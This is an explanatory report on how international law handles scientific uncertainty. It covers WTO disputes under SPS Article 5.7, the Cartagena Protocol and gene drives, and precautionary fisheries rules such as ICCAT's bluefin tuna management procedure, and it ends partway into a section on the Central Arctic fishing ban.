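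Japan's best argument was that fire blight had repeatedly crossed oceans by routes nobody had managed to trace. But the experts had found that the risk varied considerably between host plants, so an unexplained outbreak overseas was weak evidence that apples in particular carried the disease. Japan's own 1999 risk assessment had considered all possible hosts together. It had also noted that apples could introduce the disease, but had not properly evaluated the probability. The hormones ruling held that a possibility of harm can be enough for a contaminant in food, but the SPS Agreement requires an assessment of likelihood for plant diseases.

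After losing, Japan revised its rules and defended them with further research. A WTO compliance panel examined four new studies and ruled against Japan again in June 2005.

### Insufficient evidence and remaining doubt

Japan had argued that Article 5.7 covers both new uncertainty, about newly identified risks that scientists have barely studied, and unresolved uncertainty, about risks they have studied at length without reaching a conclusion. It placed fire blight in the unresolved category and accused the panel of applying the article only to new uncertainty.

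The Appellate Body replied that Article 5.7 refers to insufficient evidence, not scientific uncertainty, and that "the two concepts are not interchangeable". However, it accepted part of Japan's point, saying that a government may still use Article 5.7 when extensive research has not produced reliable or conclusive results.

Suppose scientists have published a hundred studies of whether a pest survives on imported fruit. If the studies contradict one another and nobody can explain why, a government may still lack the evidence for an adequate risk assessment, and Article 5.7 would then be available. If nearly all the studies are sound and agree that the pest dies, while a few leave open the chance that it survives in rare conditions, some uncertainty remains, but the government can assess the risk and so could not rely on Article 5.7.

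Article 5.7 is narrower than Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. A government could satisfy Principle 15 by pointing to serious possible harm and some remaining doubt, but still fail under Article 5.7 because the evidence is good enough to assess the risk.

Critics object that the distinction can limit a government's choice of how much protection to provide. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* generally defends the Appellate Body's approach to health disputes as sensitive, but questions its standards for judging whether evidence is sufficient, because they may impair that choice. A country that tolerates almost no risk may need more precise evidence than one that accepts moderate risk, so studies that are adequate for the second could be inadequate for the first. The Appellate Body moved some way towards this view in its 2008 hormones report.

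Vecchione examines another difficulty, the burden of proof. The apples panel required Japan to make the initial case that the evidence was insufficient, and Japan did not challenge this on appeal. A government in that position must show what a large body of research fails to establish, often before experts who trust that research.

The argument for the distinction is that some doubt always remains, so if doubt alone triggered Article 5.7, a government could renew a temporary ban indefinitely. A government that distrusts the prevailing view can still defend a lasting ban with rigorous minority science. The distinction therefore does little harm where experts agree for good reasons, as they did about apples. It does more harm where their confidence depends on an untested assumption, since a panel may treat the evidence as sufficient when the government's real objection is to the assumption.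 *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making* (Mercurio and Shao, 2010) concludes that WTO tribunals have balanced governments' freedom to take precautions against their trade obligations, but that the resulting case law has not developed smoothly.

### Korea's restrictions after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. Fuel melted in three reactors, and radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea. That year Korea required extra tests for radioactive substances in Japanese food other than fish and livestock products. In 2012 it banned pollock from one Japanese prefecture and cod from five. In September 2013, after news of further leaks at the plant, it banned all fishery products from eight prefectures and extended the extra tests to fish and livestock products from Japan.

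Japan challenged these measures as discriminatory and more restrictive than necessary, but did not claim a breach of Article 5.7. Korea argued that the evidence about contamination was insufficient. The panel, which reported in February 2018, decided to test each measure against the four conditions. The WTO's *Korea* (2019), the Appellate Body's report on the case, summarises its findings as follows.

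| Korean measure | Evidence insufficient? | Based on available information? | Further information sought? | Reviewed in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bans on pollock and cod, 2012 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extra tests, 2013 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on fish from eight prefectures, 2013 | No | No | Yes | No |

The panel accepted that evidence was insufficient in the weeks after the accident, when regulators did not know how much radioactive material had escaped or what kinds. Japan itself had adopted emergency measures without a risk assessment. The panel found that the evidence was no longer insufficient by 2012. Korea listed many unknowns, including how much radioactive material remained in the reactors and how contaminated the seabed was. The panel's experts answered that the best way to know what is in food is to test it, so a government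 could assess the risk to consumers without knowing everything about the source. The panel noted that both countries already used the same limit for caesium, 100 becquerels per kilogram, a tenth of the Codex level for the main caesium isotopes.

The panel also found that Korea could not show that its 2013 measures rested on available information merely by listing documents. Even the 2011 testing requirements eventually failed under Article 5.7. Korea had announced a review of its 2013 measures in 2014 but produced no evidence of work on it after September of that year, and the panel found no legitimate justification for the suspension. A lawful emergency measure can thus become unlawful while the danger that prompted it continues, simply because the government stops its review.

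However, the Appellate Body declared all these findings "moot and of no legal effect" on 11 April 2019. Korea had cited Article 5.7 as context for interpreting other articles, not to excuse its measures, and had told the panel that ruling on the provision was outside the panel's mandate. The Appellate Body agreed that the panel had exceeded its mandate, and therefore did not consider whether the panel had applied the four conditions correctly or whether Korea should have borne the burden of proof.

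The Appellate Body also reversed the findings of discrimination and excessive restriction. The panel had compared radiation levels measured in food without properly considering whether conditions in Japan's territory made future contamination more likely there. It had also focused on Korea's numerical exposure limit and neglected Korea's other aims, including keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable. The Appellate Body cannot gather its own facts and did not complete the analysis. Korea kept its restrictions, although no tribunal had found that they complied with the SPS Agreement.

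### China's seafood ban and the loss of appeals

China halted imports of all Japanese seafood on 24 August 2023, the day Japan began to release treated water from the Fukushima plant into the sea. China cited the SPS Agreement in its order. The International Atomic Energy Agency had concluded in July that the planned release would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. After Japan agreed to more international monitoring in 2024, China partly lifted the ban in June 2025 but kept it for ten prefectures. In November 2025, during a diplomatic dispute over Taiwan, Japanese media reported that China had halted imports again.

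If China defended the ban under Article 5.7, it could describe the extra monitoring as a search for information and the partial reopening as a review. It would still have to show that the evidence did not allow an adequate risk assessment. A serious obstacle would be the experts' view in the Korean case that regulators can test the food itself. A renewed ban would need new information about risk, and a dispute over Taiwan does not provide any.

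Enforcement has weakened since Korea's appeal. The United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that WTO remedies apply only to the future and become available only after the appeal process ends. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal "into the void" and avoid the consequences. As a result, a government that neglects the research or review required for a temporary ban has less reason to fear a binding ruling.

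In April 2020, nineteen WTO members created the Multi-Party Interim Arbitration Arrangement, under which they submit appeals to arbitrators while the Appellate Body cannot hear them. China was a founding member and Japan joined in 2023, so a dispute between them over seafood could reach a final decision. The United States, which brought both cases against Japan's fruit rules, has not joined.

Under these rulings, a government may impose a temporary ban when the evidence is too sparse or unreliable for an adequate risk assessment, but not merely because doubt remains after reliable research. The ban must be based on the information available when the government adopts it. To keep the ban, the government must investigate the specific risk and review the ban within a period that depends on how difficult the investigation is.

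## Genetically modified organisms: the Cartagena Protocol and the WTO biotech dispute

Under the SPS Agreement, a government that bans a product on limited evidence must keep investigating the risk. The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, adopted in January 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, leaves most of that work to the exporter. It covers trade in living modified organisms, which are plants, animals and microbes with a new combination of genes produced by modern biotechnology, such as maize that makes its own insecticide.

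The parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, dates from the Rio conference of 1992. The Protocol took effect in September 2003 and has more than 170 parties, including the European Union. The United States has joined neither treaty, and Canada and Argentina signed the Protocol but have not ratified it. All three export modified crops on a large scale, and they complained to the WTO about Europe's treatment of those crops before the Protocol took effect.

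### Importing a modified seed for the first time

If a company wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed to farmers in a country where nobody has planted it, the exporting country must notify the importing country's authority in writing, or require the company to do so. The notification describes the organism, the inserted genes and the intended use, and includes any existing risk assessment. The authority has 90 days to acknowledge the notification.

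A risk assessment under Annex III of the Protocol comes next. Assessors identify what is new about the maize, such as a toxin that kills caterpillars. They estimate how likely it is that the toxin will harm other insects or that the maize will breed with wild relatives, and how bad the consequences would be. They compare these risks with those of ordinary maize in the same environment, then recommend whether the overall risk is acceptable or manageable. If the level of risk remains uncertain, they can ask for more information or propose safeguards and monitoring. Under Annex III, they should not treat a gap in knowledge as proof of either danger or safety. The importing country may make the company carry out the assessment and pay for it.

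The authority has 270 days from the notification to approve the seed, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline by a defined period. It must give reasons for any decision other than unconditional approval. Missing the deadline does not count as consent, so the seed still cannot be imported.

Modified grain for food, animal feed or processing follows a lighter procedure under Article 11. A country that approves such a crop for its own market must tell the other parties within 15 days through a shared database. Each importing country decides under its own laws. A developing country without such laws may announce that it will rely on an Annex III risk assessment.

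### What the importing country may do with uncertainty

Article 10(6) applies when an assessment leaves open how much an organism could harm biodiversity in the importing Party, taking risks to human health into account. It provides that a "lack of scientific certainty due to insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge" on this point "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate", on the import "in order to avoid or minimize such potential adverse effects". Article 11(8) repeats the clause for grain.

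The Cartagena Protocol reaffirms Rio Principle 15 in its preamble and Article 1. Under Principle 15, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone action. Article 10(6) of the Protocol instead allows an importing country to act despite scientific uncertainty, without obliging it to refuse an import. Unlike Principle 15, it does not require the feared harm to be serious or irreversible, or the measure to be cost-effective. An importer therefore need not show under this clause that a ban's benefits justify its costs, or that a cheaper measure would be inadequate.

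The clause also sets no time limit. A country that refuses the maize seed may keep refusing it for decades without commissioning any research, which Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement would not allow.

The clause is narrower than Principle 15 in that the uncertainty must result from insufficient information. An exporter could argue that it does not apply where scientists have plenty of data but interpret them differently. The importer could reply that such disagreements usually persist because the decisive data are missing. No international tribunal has ruled on the point. Either way, Article 10 requires a risk assessment before every decision.

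Article 12 lets the exporting country or company request a review of a decision under Article 10 if changed circumstances could alter the risk assessment or new scientific or technical information has become available. The importing country must answer within 90 days and give reasons, but it may repeat its refusal. The exporter therefore has to produce the evidence that might end a ban. The importing country may also change its decision at any time in the light of new science, for instance by withdrawing an approval. The right to request a review covers only decisions under Article 10, not refusals of grain under Article 11.

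### The Protocol and trade agreements

An importer that relies on Article 10(6) may still face a complaint at the WTO. During the negotiations, the main exporters of modified crops wanted a clause to preserve their rights under trade agreements, and the European Union resisted it. The preamble includes language for both sides. One recital states that the Protocol does not imply a change in a party's rights and obligations under existing agreements. The next adds that the first "is not intended to subordinate this Protocol to other international agreements".

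Lawyers usually settle a clash between two treaties by asking whether one gives way to the other. If neither does, the later treaty generally prevails between states that have joined both. An exporter can cite the recital on existing rights to argue that the Protocol gives way, and an importer can cite the next recital to deny it. Neither recital creates a rule of priority, because both are in the preamble. The safest reading is that governments should apply the two treaties together where they can, for example by assessing a modified crop under Annex III in a way that also meets the SPS Agreement.

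### Europe's unofficial moratorium

The European Community approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and August 2003. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the Community adopted rules on labelling and tracing modified products. No law imposed a moratorium, and the Community denied having one. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the United States complained that the stoppage had encouraged some developing countries to restrict trade in biotech products and impede research.

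The United States, Canada and Argentina requested a panel, which the WTO established in August 2003. The panel could not finish within the usual six months and postponed its report repeatedly, as Wüger noted in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report* (2006). The WTO published the final report, *European Communities* (2006), on 29 September 2006, and it ran to about a thousand pages.

The panel read the SPS Agreement broadly enough to cover most of the environmental concerns. For example, a modified plant that grew where it was not wanted could count as a "pest". Europe therefore had to justify its measures under the agreement's scientific requirements.

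The WTO panel found that a de facto moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003. It treated the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure, not as a health measure, because Europe had not used it to achieve a chosen level of protection. Europe therefore did not have to show a risk assessment for it, but the SPS Agreement also requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel found undue delay in the moratorium as a whole and in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined.

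Europe argued that the science was still developing and that caution justified waiting. The panel accepted that regulators could handle applications prudently, but held that they still had to reach decisions and could not leave applications open indefinitely. If the evidence on a crop was poor, Europe could have rejected the application, approved it with conditions, or considered a provisional ban under Article 5.7.

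The panel ruled against a halt in approvals that nobody had formally adopted or justified, so it never decided whether Europe could have openly suspended all approvals for a fixed period. An open suspension would probably have counted as a health measure, and Europe would have needed either a risk assessment or Article 5.7 to support it.

### National bans on approved crops

Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg had also imposed a total of nine bans on particular crops that the Community had already approved. European law let a member state do this provisionally if it had good reason to think that a product was dangerous. Austria, for example, feared that the toxin in one type of maize would harm insects other than the pest it targeted.

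Europe defended the member states' bans under Article 5.7. The panel departed from the approach in the Japanese apples case and treated the provision as a right rather than an exception, so the complaining countries had to show that the bans failed its conditions. They pointed to Europe's own scientific committees, which had assessed each crop before approval and had not changed their conclusions after reading the member states' objections. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the panel found nothing in the record to indicate that the evidence was insufficient for a risk assessment. Europe therefore could not rely on Article 5.7 to justify the bans.

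Europe had argued that whether scientific evidence is sufficient depends on how much protection a legislature wants. The panel disagreed, because a legislature's goals do not determine whether scientists can evaluate a hazard. Europe's argument deserved more consideration, since a completed assessment may have omitted questions that worried the member states, such as slow ecological change.

The bans then had to rest on a risk assessment under Article 5.1, and none did. The member states submitted documents that raised concerns but did not evaluate how likely the harm was. The panel said that if a risk assessment identified uncertainties or limits, a government might be justified in adopting a stricter measure than others would. But the committees' assessments favoured the crops, and the member states had not shown how any doubts in them warranted a complete ban.

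Europe did not appeal, and the WTO adopted the report on 21 November 2006. Canada and Argentina later settled with Europe. Since 2015 EU law has let member states restrict the cultivation of modified crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, provided that these do not conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk. A government that does not want the crops therefore no longer has to give a scientific reason for restricting their cultivation.

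### Why the panel set the Protocol aside

Europe had asked the panel to interpret the SPS Agreement in light of the Protocol. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties tells interpreters to take account of other rules of international law "applicable in the relations between the parties". The panel took "the parties" to mean every party to the treaty being interpreted, in this case every WTO member. Some WTO members, including all three complaining countries, had not ratified the Protocol, so it did not meet that test.

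The panel added that it could consult other treaties, as it might a dictionary, to find the ordinary meaning of a word, but saw no need to. In 2006, a study group of the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps develop international law, criticised the panel's reading. Under that reading, almost no environmental treaty could influence the interpretation of WTO law, because almost none has all WTO members as parties.

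The Protocol might not have helped Europe's defence in any case. Its Article 10 sets a deadline for decisions, and the article's clause on uncertainty applies only where information is insufficient. The panel did not accept that this was true of the banned crops.

Europe also argued that precaution had become a general principle of international law, and so would bind the complaining countries even if they had not ratified the Protocol. The panel observed that scholars and governments still disagreed about this, and that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised the principle as general or customary law. It declined to settle the question because it could decide the case without doing so. This left the principle's status in WTO law unchanged since the first hormones report eight years earlier.

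### Gene drives and synthetic biology

The Protocol's approval procedure works best for goods that arrive in a shipment. An engineered gene drive is a genetic change that an animal or plant passes to more than half of its offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A modified mosquito can fly across a border without any exporter to notify the neighbouring country. The Protocol addresses this mainly by requiring a party to warn states that an unintended release might affect.

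In 2016, campaigners asked the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity for a moratorium on gene drives, but did not get one. Instead, the parties' 2018 decision called on governments to apply a precautionary approach, and to "only consider" releasing gene-drive organisms, even in experiments, after sound case-by-case risk assessments and with measures in place to manage the risks. Where appropriate, governments should also seek the consent of the Indigenous peoples and local communities whom a release might affect. The decision amounts to a halt on releases until these conditions are met, but it is worded as a recommendation and lets each government judge whether they have been.

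Synthetic biology is a wider field that includes designing or redesigning organisms and their genes. After talks in Nairobi in the summer of 2026, the CBD Secretariat's *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026) reported "widespread consensus" on issues around it. Third World Network, a campaign group that was critical of industry claims about the technology, reported that major differences remained and that the draft decision was still "heavily bracketed", meaning delegates had not agreed on much of the wording.

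The Convention's conference in Yerevan, Armenia, ended on 31 October 2026. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of living modified organisms but does not describe their terms. Down To Earth's news report *Yerevan Pathway* gives the same list. Neither mentions a moratorium.

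### The vote on a moratorium in Abu Dhabi

A moratorium came much closer at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, non-governmental organisations and Indigenous peoples' organisations. At its October 2025 congress, members voted on a motion against releasing genetically engineered wild species, which lost by one vote, according to Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*. Members then adopted a policy of case-by-case evaluation with 88 per cent in favour. Neither vote could bind states. IUCN (2025) called the policy the first global one on synthetic biology and nature conservation. It covers uses in conservation, and uses in farming, industry and medicine that could affect nature.

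The motion's supporters relied on irreversibility. One version of the text, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), called the engineering of wild species irreversible and its effects unforeseeable, and cited the precautionary principle. After the vote, more than 100 scientists and policy experts protested in an open letter that no robust framework could "guarantee" that releases would cause no ecological harm. They were particularly worried about bees engineered to tolerate pesticides.

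Susan Lieberman of the Wildlife Conservation Society, who voted against the moratorium, replied that a blanket pause would rule out tools that could protect both people and wildlife. Her objection is strongest where a species is already disappearing, since extinction is irreversible too. A moratorium avoids the unknown effects of a release, but it also allows any harm the release might have prevented.

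The letter's demand for a guarantee is also hard to satisfy, because no study can rule out every ecological effect. The judges in the hormones case had refused to count that kind of permanent doubt as a risk. The supporters have a better argument, which is that some organisms are harder to recall than others. If a modified seed proves harmful, a government can ban its sale, though some plants may persist. It may have no way to recall a gene drive that has spread through a wild population. Case-by-case evaluation can take account of this difference if regulators refuse a release when they cannot test its spread or reverse it.

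Under the Protocol, a country may refuse the first import of a living modified organism for as long as information about its effects remains insufficient, if it assesses the risk and gives reasons. Under the WTO ruling, a government that wants to stop approving a technology must make a decision and defend it. It cannot rely on delay, or call the evidence insufficient when an adequate risk assessment already exists.

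## Fish stocks: limits and responses agreed in advance

Governments that share a fish stock have a strong incentive to put off cutting catches. Each country's fleet gains from fishing next season, all of them lose later if the stock collapses, and scientists can rarely say exactly how many fish remain. International fisheries law is meant to reduce the delay by having states choose a danger level, and a response to it, before the stock reaches that level.

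The main treaty is the UN Fish Stocks Agreement (United Nations, 1995), which diplomats adopted in August 1995 and which took effect in 2001. It covers fish that move between national waters and the high seas (the ocean beyond any country's jurisdiction) and fish that migrate over long distances, such as tuna. Its rules on precaution apply in national waters as well as on the high seas.

### Article 6 and Annex II

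Under Article 6 of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, states must be "more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate". They may not use inadequate information as a reason for "postponing or failing to take" conservation measures. Like the Cartagena Protocol's clause on uncertainty, the article omits Principle 15's conditions about serious harm and cost. Unlike the WTO's Article 5.7, it requires more caution as the data get worse.

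Annex II expresses this caution through numerical reference points. A reference point is a value, estimated by an agreed scientific procedure, that describes the state of a stock or how heavily fleets fish it. States need both limit and target reference points for each stock. Limit reference points mark the boundary of safe fishing, and the risk of crossing one must be "very low". Target reference points describe what managers are aiming for, and a fishery may exceed them in some years but not on average.

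Managers had often aimed for the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can support indefinitely. Annex II instead makes the fishing rate that produces this yield a minimum standard for limits. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN talks, called the guidelines a significant step forward because of this change from a goal to a limit.

States must also decide beforehand what they will do if a stock crosses a reference point. They must act as the stock approaches that point to keep it from crossing, and if it crosses anyway, they must take the agreed action "without delay". The action must aim to restore the stock, but the agreement does not set the size of any cut. A rule that closes the fishery could therefore comply, and so could one that cuts the catch by a tenth.

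A state that lacks the data to set reference points must set provisional ones, for example by analogy with a similar and better-known stock, then monitor the fishery more closely and revise them as information improves. For a new fishery, states must adopt cautious measures "as soon as possible", including limits on catch and fishing effort. Those measures stay in force until there are enough data to assess whether the fishery is sustainable, and any growth after that should be gradual where appropriate. If a natural event sharply reduces a stock, or fishing seriously threatens it, states must take emergency measures at once. These must be temporary and based on the best scientific evidence available.

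### How uncertainty changes the limit

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, has a simple way of turning doubt into tonnes of fish. Guidelines that ICES (2017) published use this formula:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Blim, the limit reference point, is the weight of breeding adults below which the stock may fail to produce enough young. Bpa is a higher, precautionary level that managers compare with the latest estimate of the stock.

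σ (sigma) measures the uncertainty of that estimate. It is the standard error of the estimate's natural logarithm, and a σ of 0.2 means a typical error of about 20 per cent in either direction. Scientists use logarithms because errors in counting fish tend to be proportional to the size of the stock, and exp converts the result back from logarithms. The number 1.645 comes from the bell curve, in which 95 per cent of values lie below a point 1.645 standard errors above the average.

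If Blim is 100,000 tonnes and σ is 0.2, Bpa is 100,000 × exp(1.645 × 0.2), or about 139,000 tonnes. Magnusson's *Bpa*, the documentation for a piece of fisheries software, explains that comparing the stock estimate with Bpa shows whether managers can be at least 95 per cent sure that the stock is above Blim. An estimate of 120,000 tonnes is above Blim but below Bpa, and with this much uncertainty there is roughly an 18 per cent chance that the true figure is below Blim.

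If σ doubles to 0.4, Bpa rises to about 193,000 tonnes. If better surveys cut σ to 0.1, Bpa falls to about 118,000 tonnes. Poor data therefore reduce the fleet's catch, which gives fishing countries a reason to pay for research. The extra margin applies without proof that the stock is in trouble.

The countries that share Norwegian spring-spawning herring adopted a plan with this structure in 1999. They set a critical level of 2.5 million tonnes and a precautionary level of 5 million, which would correspond to a σ of about 0.42 under the ICES formula. They agreed to keep the fishing mortality rate, a measure of the share of the stock that fleets kill each year, below 0.125 when the stock was above 5 million tonnes, and to reduce the rate when the stock was below that level.

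The formula covers only part of what scientists do not know. σ describes the error in the stock estimate if the underlying model is right. If the model misjudges how many fish die naturally, the estimate can be wrong by much more. Blim is also an estimate. Ecosystems change too, and ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) treats reference points based on maximum sustainable yield as valid for only about five to ten years. A stock above its limit can still leave too little food for seabirds, the concern that led Britain to close its North Sea sandeel fishery in 2024. The choice of 95 per cent rather than 80 or 99 is a decision about how much risk to accept, and it cannot be settled from the data.

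### The Atlantic bluefin tuna rule

Atlantic bluefin is a large and very valuable tuna. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), whose members include the European Union, Japan, Canada and the United States, sets one catch limit for the western Atlantic and another for the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean. In 2007 the eastern limit was 29,500 tonnes. ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)*, a summary by the commission's scientists, puts the actual eastern catch that year at about 61,000 tonnes, nearly half of it an estimate of unreported fish.

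ICCAT then cut the limit sharply and tightened enforcement. Eastern catches fell below 10,000 tonnes in 2011, the stock recovered, and by 2020 the limit was back up to 36,000 tonnes. Members still had to negotiate each limit, often from uncertain scientific advice. When ICCAT (2022) adopted an automatic rule, which it calls a management procedure, it acknowledged that the commission had often struggled to decide limits and that poor data had made it hard for scientists to give robust advice.

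The procedure does not try to estimate the total number of fish. It uses five indices of abundance for each area, including surveys of larvae, counts from aircraft and catch rates in particular fisheries. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Scientists rescale each index so that its average over a past reference period is 1.
2. They combine the five into a weighted average, with more weight on the less erratic indices, and average the result over three years.
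3. They multiply this figure by a fixed amount to get a catch. If the combined index is below 1, the catch falls faster than the index.
4. They halve the change on a logarithmic scale, so that a formula result 44 per cent above the old limit becomes a rise of 20 per cent.
5. They cap the change at 20 per cent up or 35 per cent down, and ignore changes below 50 tonnes in the west or 1,000 tonnes in the east. In the first three-year cycle the cap on cuts was 10 per cent.

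The new limit applies for three years. If data for one index are missing in a given year, the procedure leaves that index out. Scientists left out trap catches from Morocco and Portugal for 2023 and 2024 because changes in how the traps operated had made the figures misleading.

The caps protect fishers from sudden losses, but they can slow the response to a decline. Suppose the western index falls from 1 to 0.6 and nothing else changes. The basic formula would cut the catch by 64 per cent. The fourth step reduces the cut to 40 per cent, and the cap reduces it to 35. The fleet would then take 65 per cent of its old catch from a stock at 60 per cent of its old size. That is slightly heavier fishing than before the fall, and it would continue for three years.

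ICCAT's scientists accounted for this by testing the rule, caps included, before the commission adopted it. They built 48 models of the two stocks, each with different assumptions about, for example, how the fish breed and mix, and simulated 30 years with each model 48 times. The chosen rule had to give each stock at least a 60 per cent chance of ending up healthy and not overfished. It also had to keep the chance of either stock falling below its limit reference point to 15 per cent or less. The second test covered only years 11 to 30, because some models began with a depleted stock that needed time to rebuild.

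A 15 per cent chance is hard to describe as the "very low" risk that Annex II requires. It is not directly comparable with the 5 per cent in the ICES formula, because the ICES figure concerns a single year and ICCAT's covers the lowest point in two decades. But ICCAT's members chose 15 per cent while also trying to maximise catches, and a different balance between limiting risk and maximising catches would have produced a different rule.

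The commission must adopt the resulting limits unless its scientists, who check every year, identify "exceptional circumstances", meaning conditions outside those they tested. A full review of the procedure is due by 2028 and every six years after that.

### What happened when the rule called for a cut

For 2023 to 2025 the procedure kept the western limit at 2,726 tonnes and raised the eastern one to 40,570, and ICCAT adopted both. The western catch in 2024 was 2,961 tonnes. Countries may carry some unused quota forward, so a total above the limit does not prove that any country exceeded its share, but the United States did exceed its own. NOAA Fisheries' *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Fisheries 2025 Year in Review* (2026) called the American catch "a bit too good". ICCAT's rules require a country to subtract its full excess from its quota the following year. Recreational anglers caught 78 per cent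 of the American excess, and their 2025 quota fell from 297.4 to 187.3 tonnes, according to the fishing blog One Angler's Voyage (2026).

The next calculation, in 2025, was the first real test of whether members would accept a cut. The procedure produced a lower limit in the west and a much higher one in the east. But scientists had new evidence suggesting that the western stock was larger than they had assumed. It came from close-kin mark-recapture, a genetic method that estimates the number of adults from how often parents and offspring turn up in samples. The scientists could not agree whether this counted as exceptional circumstances, so they gave the commission both the original result and one from a version retuned to the genetic data.

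| Catch limit, tonnes a year | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Previous limit, 2023–2025 | 40,570 | 2,726 |
| Original procedure, 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 2,568 |
| Retuned procedure, 2026–2028 | 45,191 | 2,963 |
| Limit adopted, 2026–2028 | 48,403 | 3,081.6 |

The genetic data raised the western figure but lowered the eastern one. ICCAT took the higher result in the east and exceeded both results in the west. ICCAT (2025) accepted that the original procedure applied unless scientists had confirmed exceptional circumstances, and that it gave a western limit of 2,568 tonnes. But because a catch of up to 120 per cent of the calculated limit does not count as exceptional, it used that tolerance for overfishing to justify setting the western limit at exactly 120 per cent. A press release by ICCAT (2025) still described both limits as based on the procedure. The commission promised to follow the procedure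 "strictly" for 2029 to 2031.

The extra 514 tonnes are about 1 per cent of the two limits combined, and the genetic evidence gave members some reason to think that the western stock could support more fishing. But the rule was meant to stop members from picking the most convenient result, and they did exactly that the first time the rule produced a cut in the western limit.

In January 2026 the United States announced that it would stop counting recreational catches against its quota and reserve the quota for commercial boats. The exchange that followed is in ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation regarding recreational catches* (2026). The United States argued that the western rules did not require countries to count these fish. Canada, the European Union and Japan replied that the limit covered all fishing, because the scientists had tested the procedure on that assumption.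 The European Union added that ICCAT had already "stretched the scientific advice to the maximum". Japan put American recreational catches in 2024 at 451 tonnes. If every country used its full quota and American anglers caught as much as in 2024, the western catch would be about 38 per cent above the original procedure's figure.

ICCAT's secretariat disagreed with the American reading but said it had no authority to interpret the commission's decisions. A catch above 3,081.6 tonnes in any year would now count as an exceptional circumstance. If a country overfishes two years running, members can also cut its quota by at least 125 per cent of the excess and restrict imports of its bluefin, but they must agree to impose these penalties. ICCAT has got results from a smaller country. Senegal had rarely reported any bluefin before it caught 225 tonnes in 2024. Its government seized the fish, fined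 the vessel's owner the legal maximum and gave most of the catch to charity, according to ICCAT's *Report of the Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2* (2026).

### Whether states obey such rules and stocks recover

Members have found it easier to follow these rules when the rules allow larger catches. The commission has set North Atlantic albacore limits by a formula since 2017 (ICCAT, 2024). In November 2026 an update of that formula raised the limit from 47,251 to 50,000 tonnes, according to Europa Press' *La Xunta destaca que los acuerdos del ICCAT dan "estabilidad"* (2026). A record of increases is weak evidence of how members would respond to a large cut.

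The strongest case for recovery is southern bluefin, a separate species whose fishing nations had taken a dispute over its science to an international tribunal in 1999. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted a procedure in 2011, when the breeding stock was at about 5 per cent of its original level. Its latest reported assessment puts the stock at 28 per cent, with a range of 21 to 37. The aim was an even chance of passing 30 per cent by 2035, and scientists now expect the stock to meet that target by 2028. The commission had already cut catches before the procedure took effect, so the procedure does not account for all of the recovery, but it kept later catch increases in line with the stock's growth.

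Broader studies provide better evidence that fisheries management works than that any one type of rule does. In 2020 Ray Hilborn and colleagues found that, on average, stocks that scientists regularly assess were increasing, while regions with less developed management fished about three times as hard and had half the abundance. Regularly assessed stocks tend to belong to richer countries with better enforcement, so the comparison does not show how much agreeing responses in advance helps. When no rule makes scientific advice binding, governments often bargain over catch limits instead of following it. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2016 that European ministers set catch limits an average of about 20 per cent above scientific advice between 2001 and 2015.

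Negotiators can also weaken a rule before it takes effect. In 2026 a working group on Pacific bluefin recommended an interim procedure that loosened the cap on changes for 2027 and 2028. According to a meeting report by the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), the conservation group Pew urged members not to make further ad hoc changes and to accept any cuts the procedure later required.

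ICCAT was more cautious about the North Atlantic shortfin mako, a shark that fleets have had to release since its numbers fell sharply. A new assessment in 2026 was more encouraging, but scientists had limited data and disagreed about how fast the species grows. Members rejected an American proposal to resume some fishing and kept the ban, according to Down To Earth's *Atlantic tuna commission agrees on shark finning rules* (2026). The regional government of Galicia, in Spain, objected that the assessment showed that overfishing had ended. ICCAT raised the limit for western bluefin tuna, although the evidence that its numbers had improved was also contested.

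### The Central Arctic Ocean fishing ban

Sea ice used to cover the high seas around the North Pole all year, making fishing there impossible. As the ice retreated, the surrounding states saw that fleets might reach waters where nobody knew which fish lived, in what numbers, or what depended on them for food. Under Article 6 of the Fish Stocks Agreement, these states could have allowed a new fishery with cautious catch limits, but they went further and barred commercial fishing before it began.

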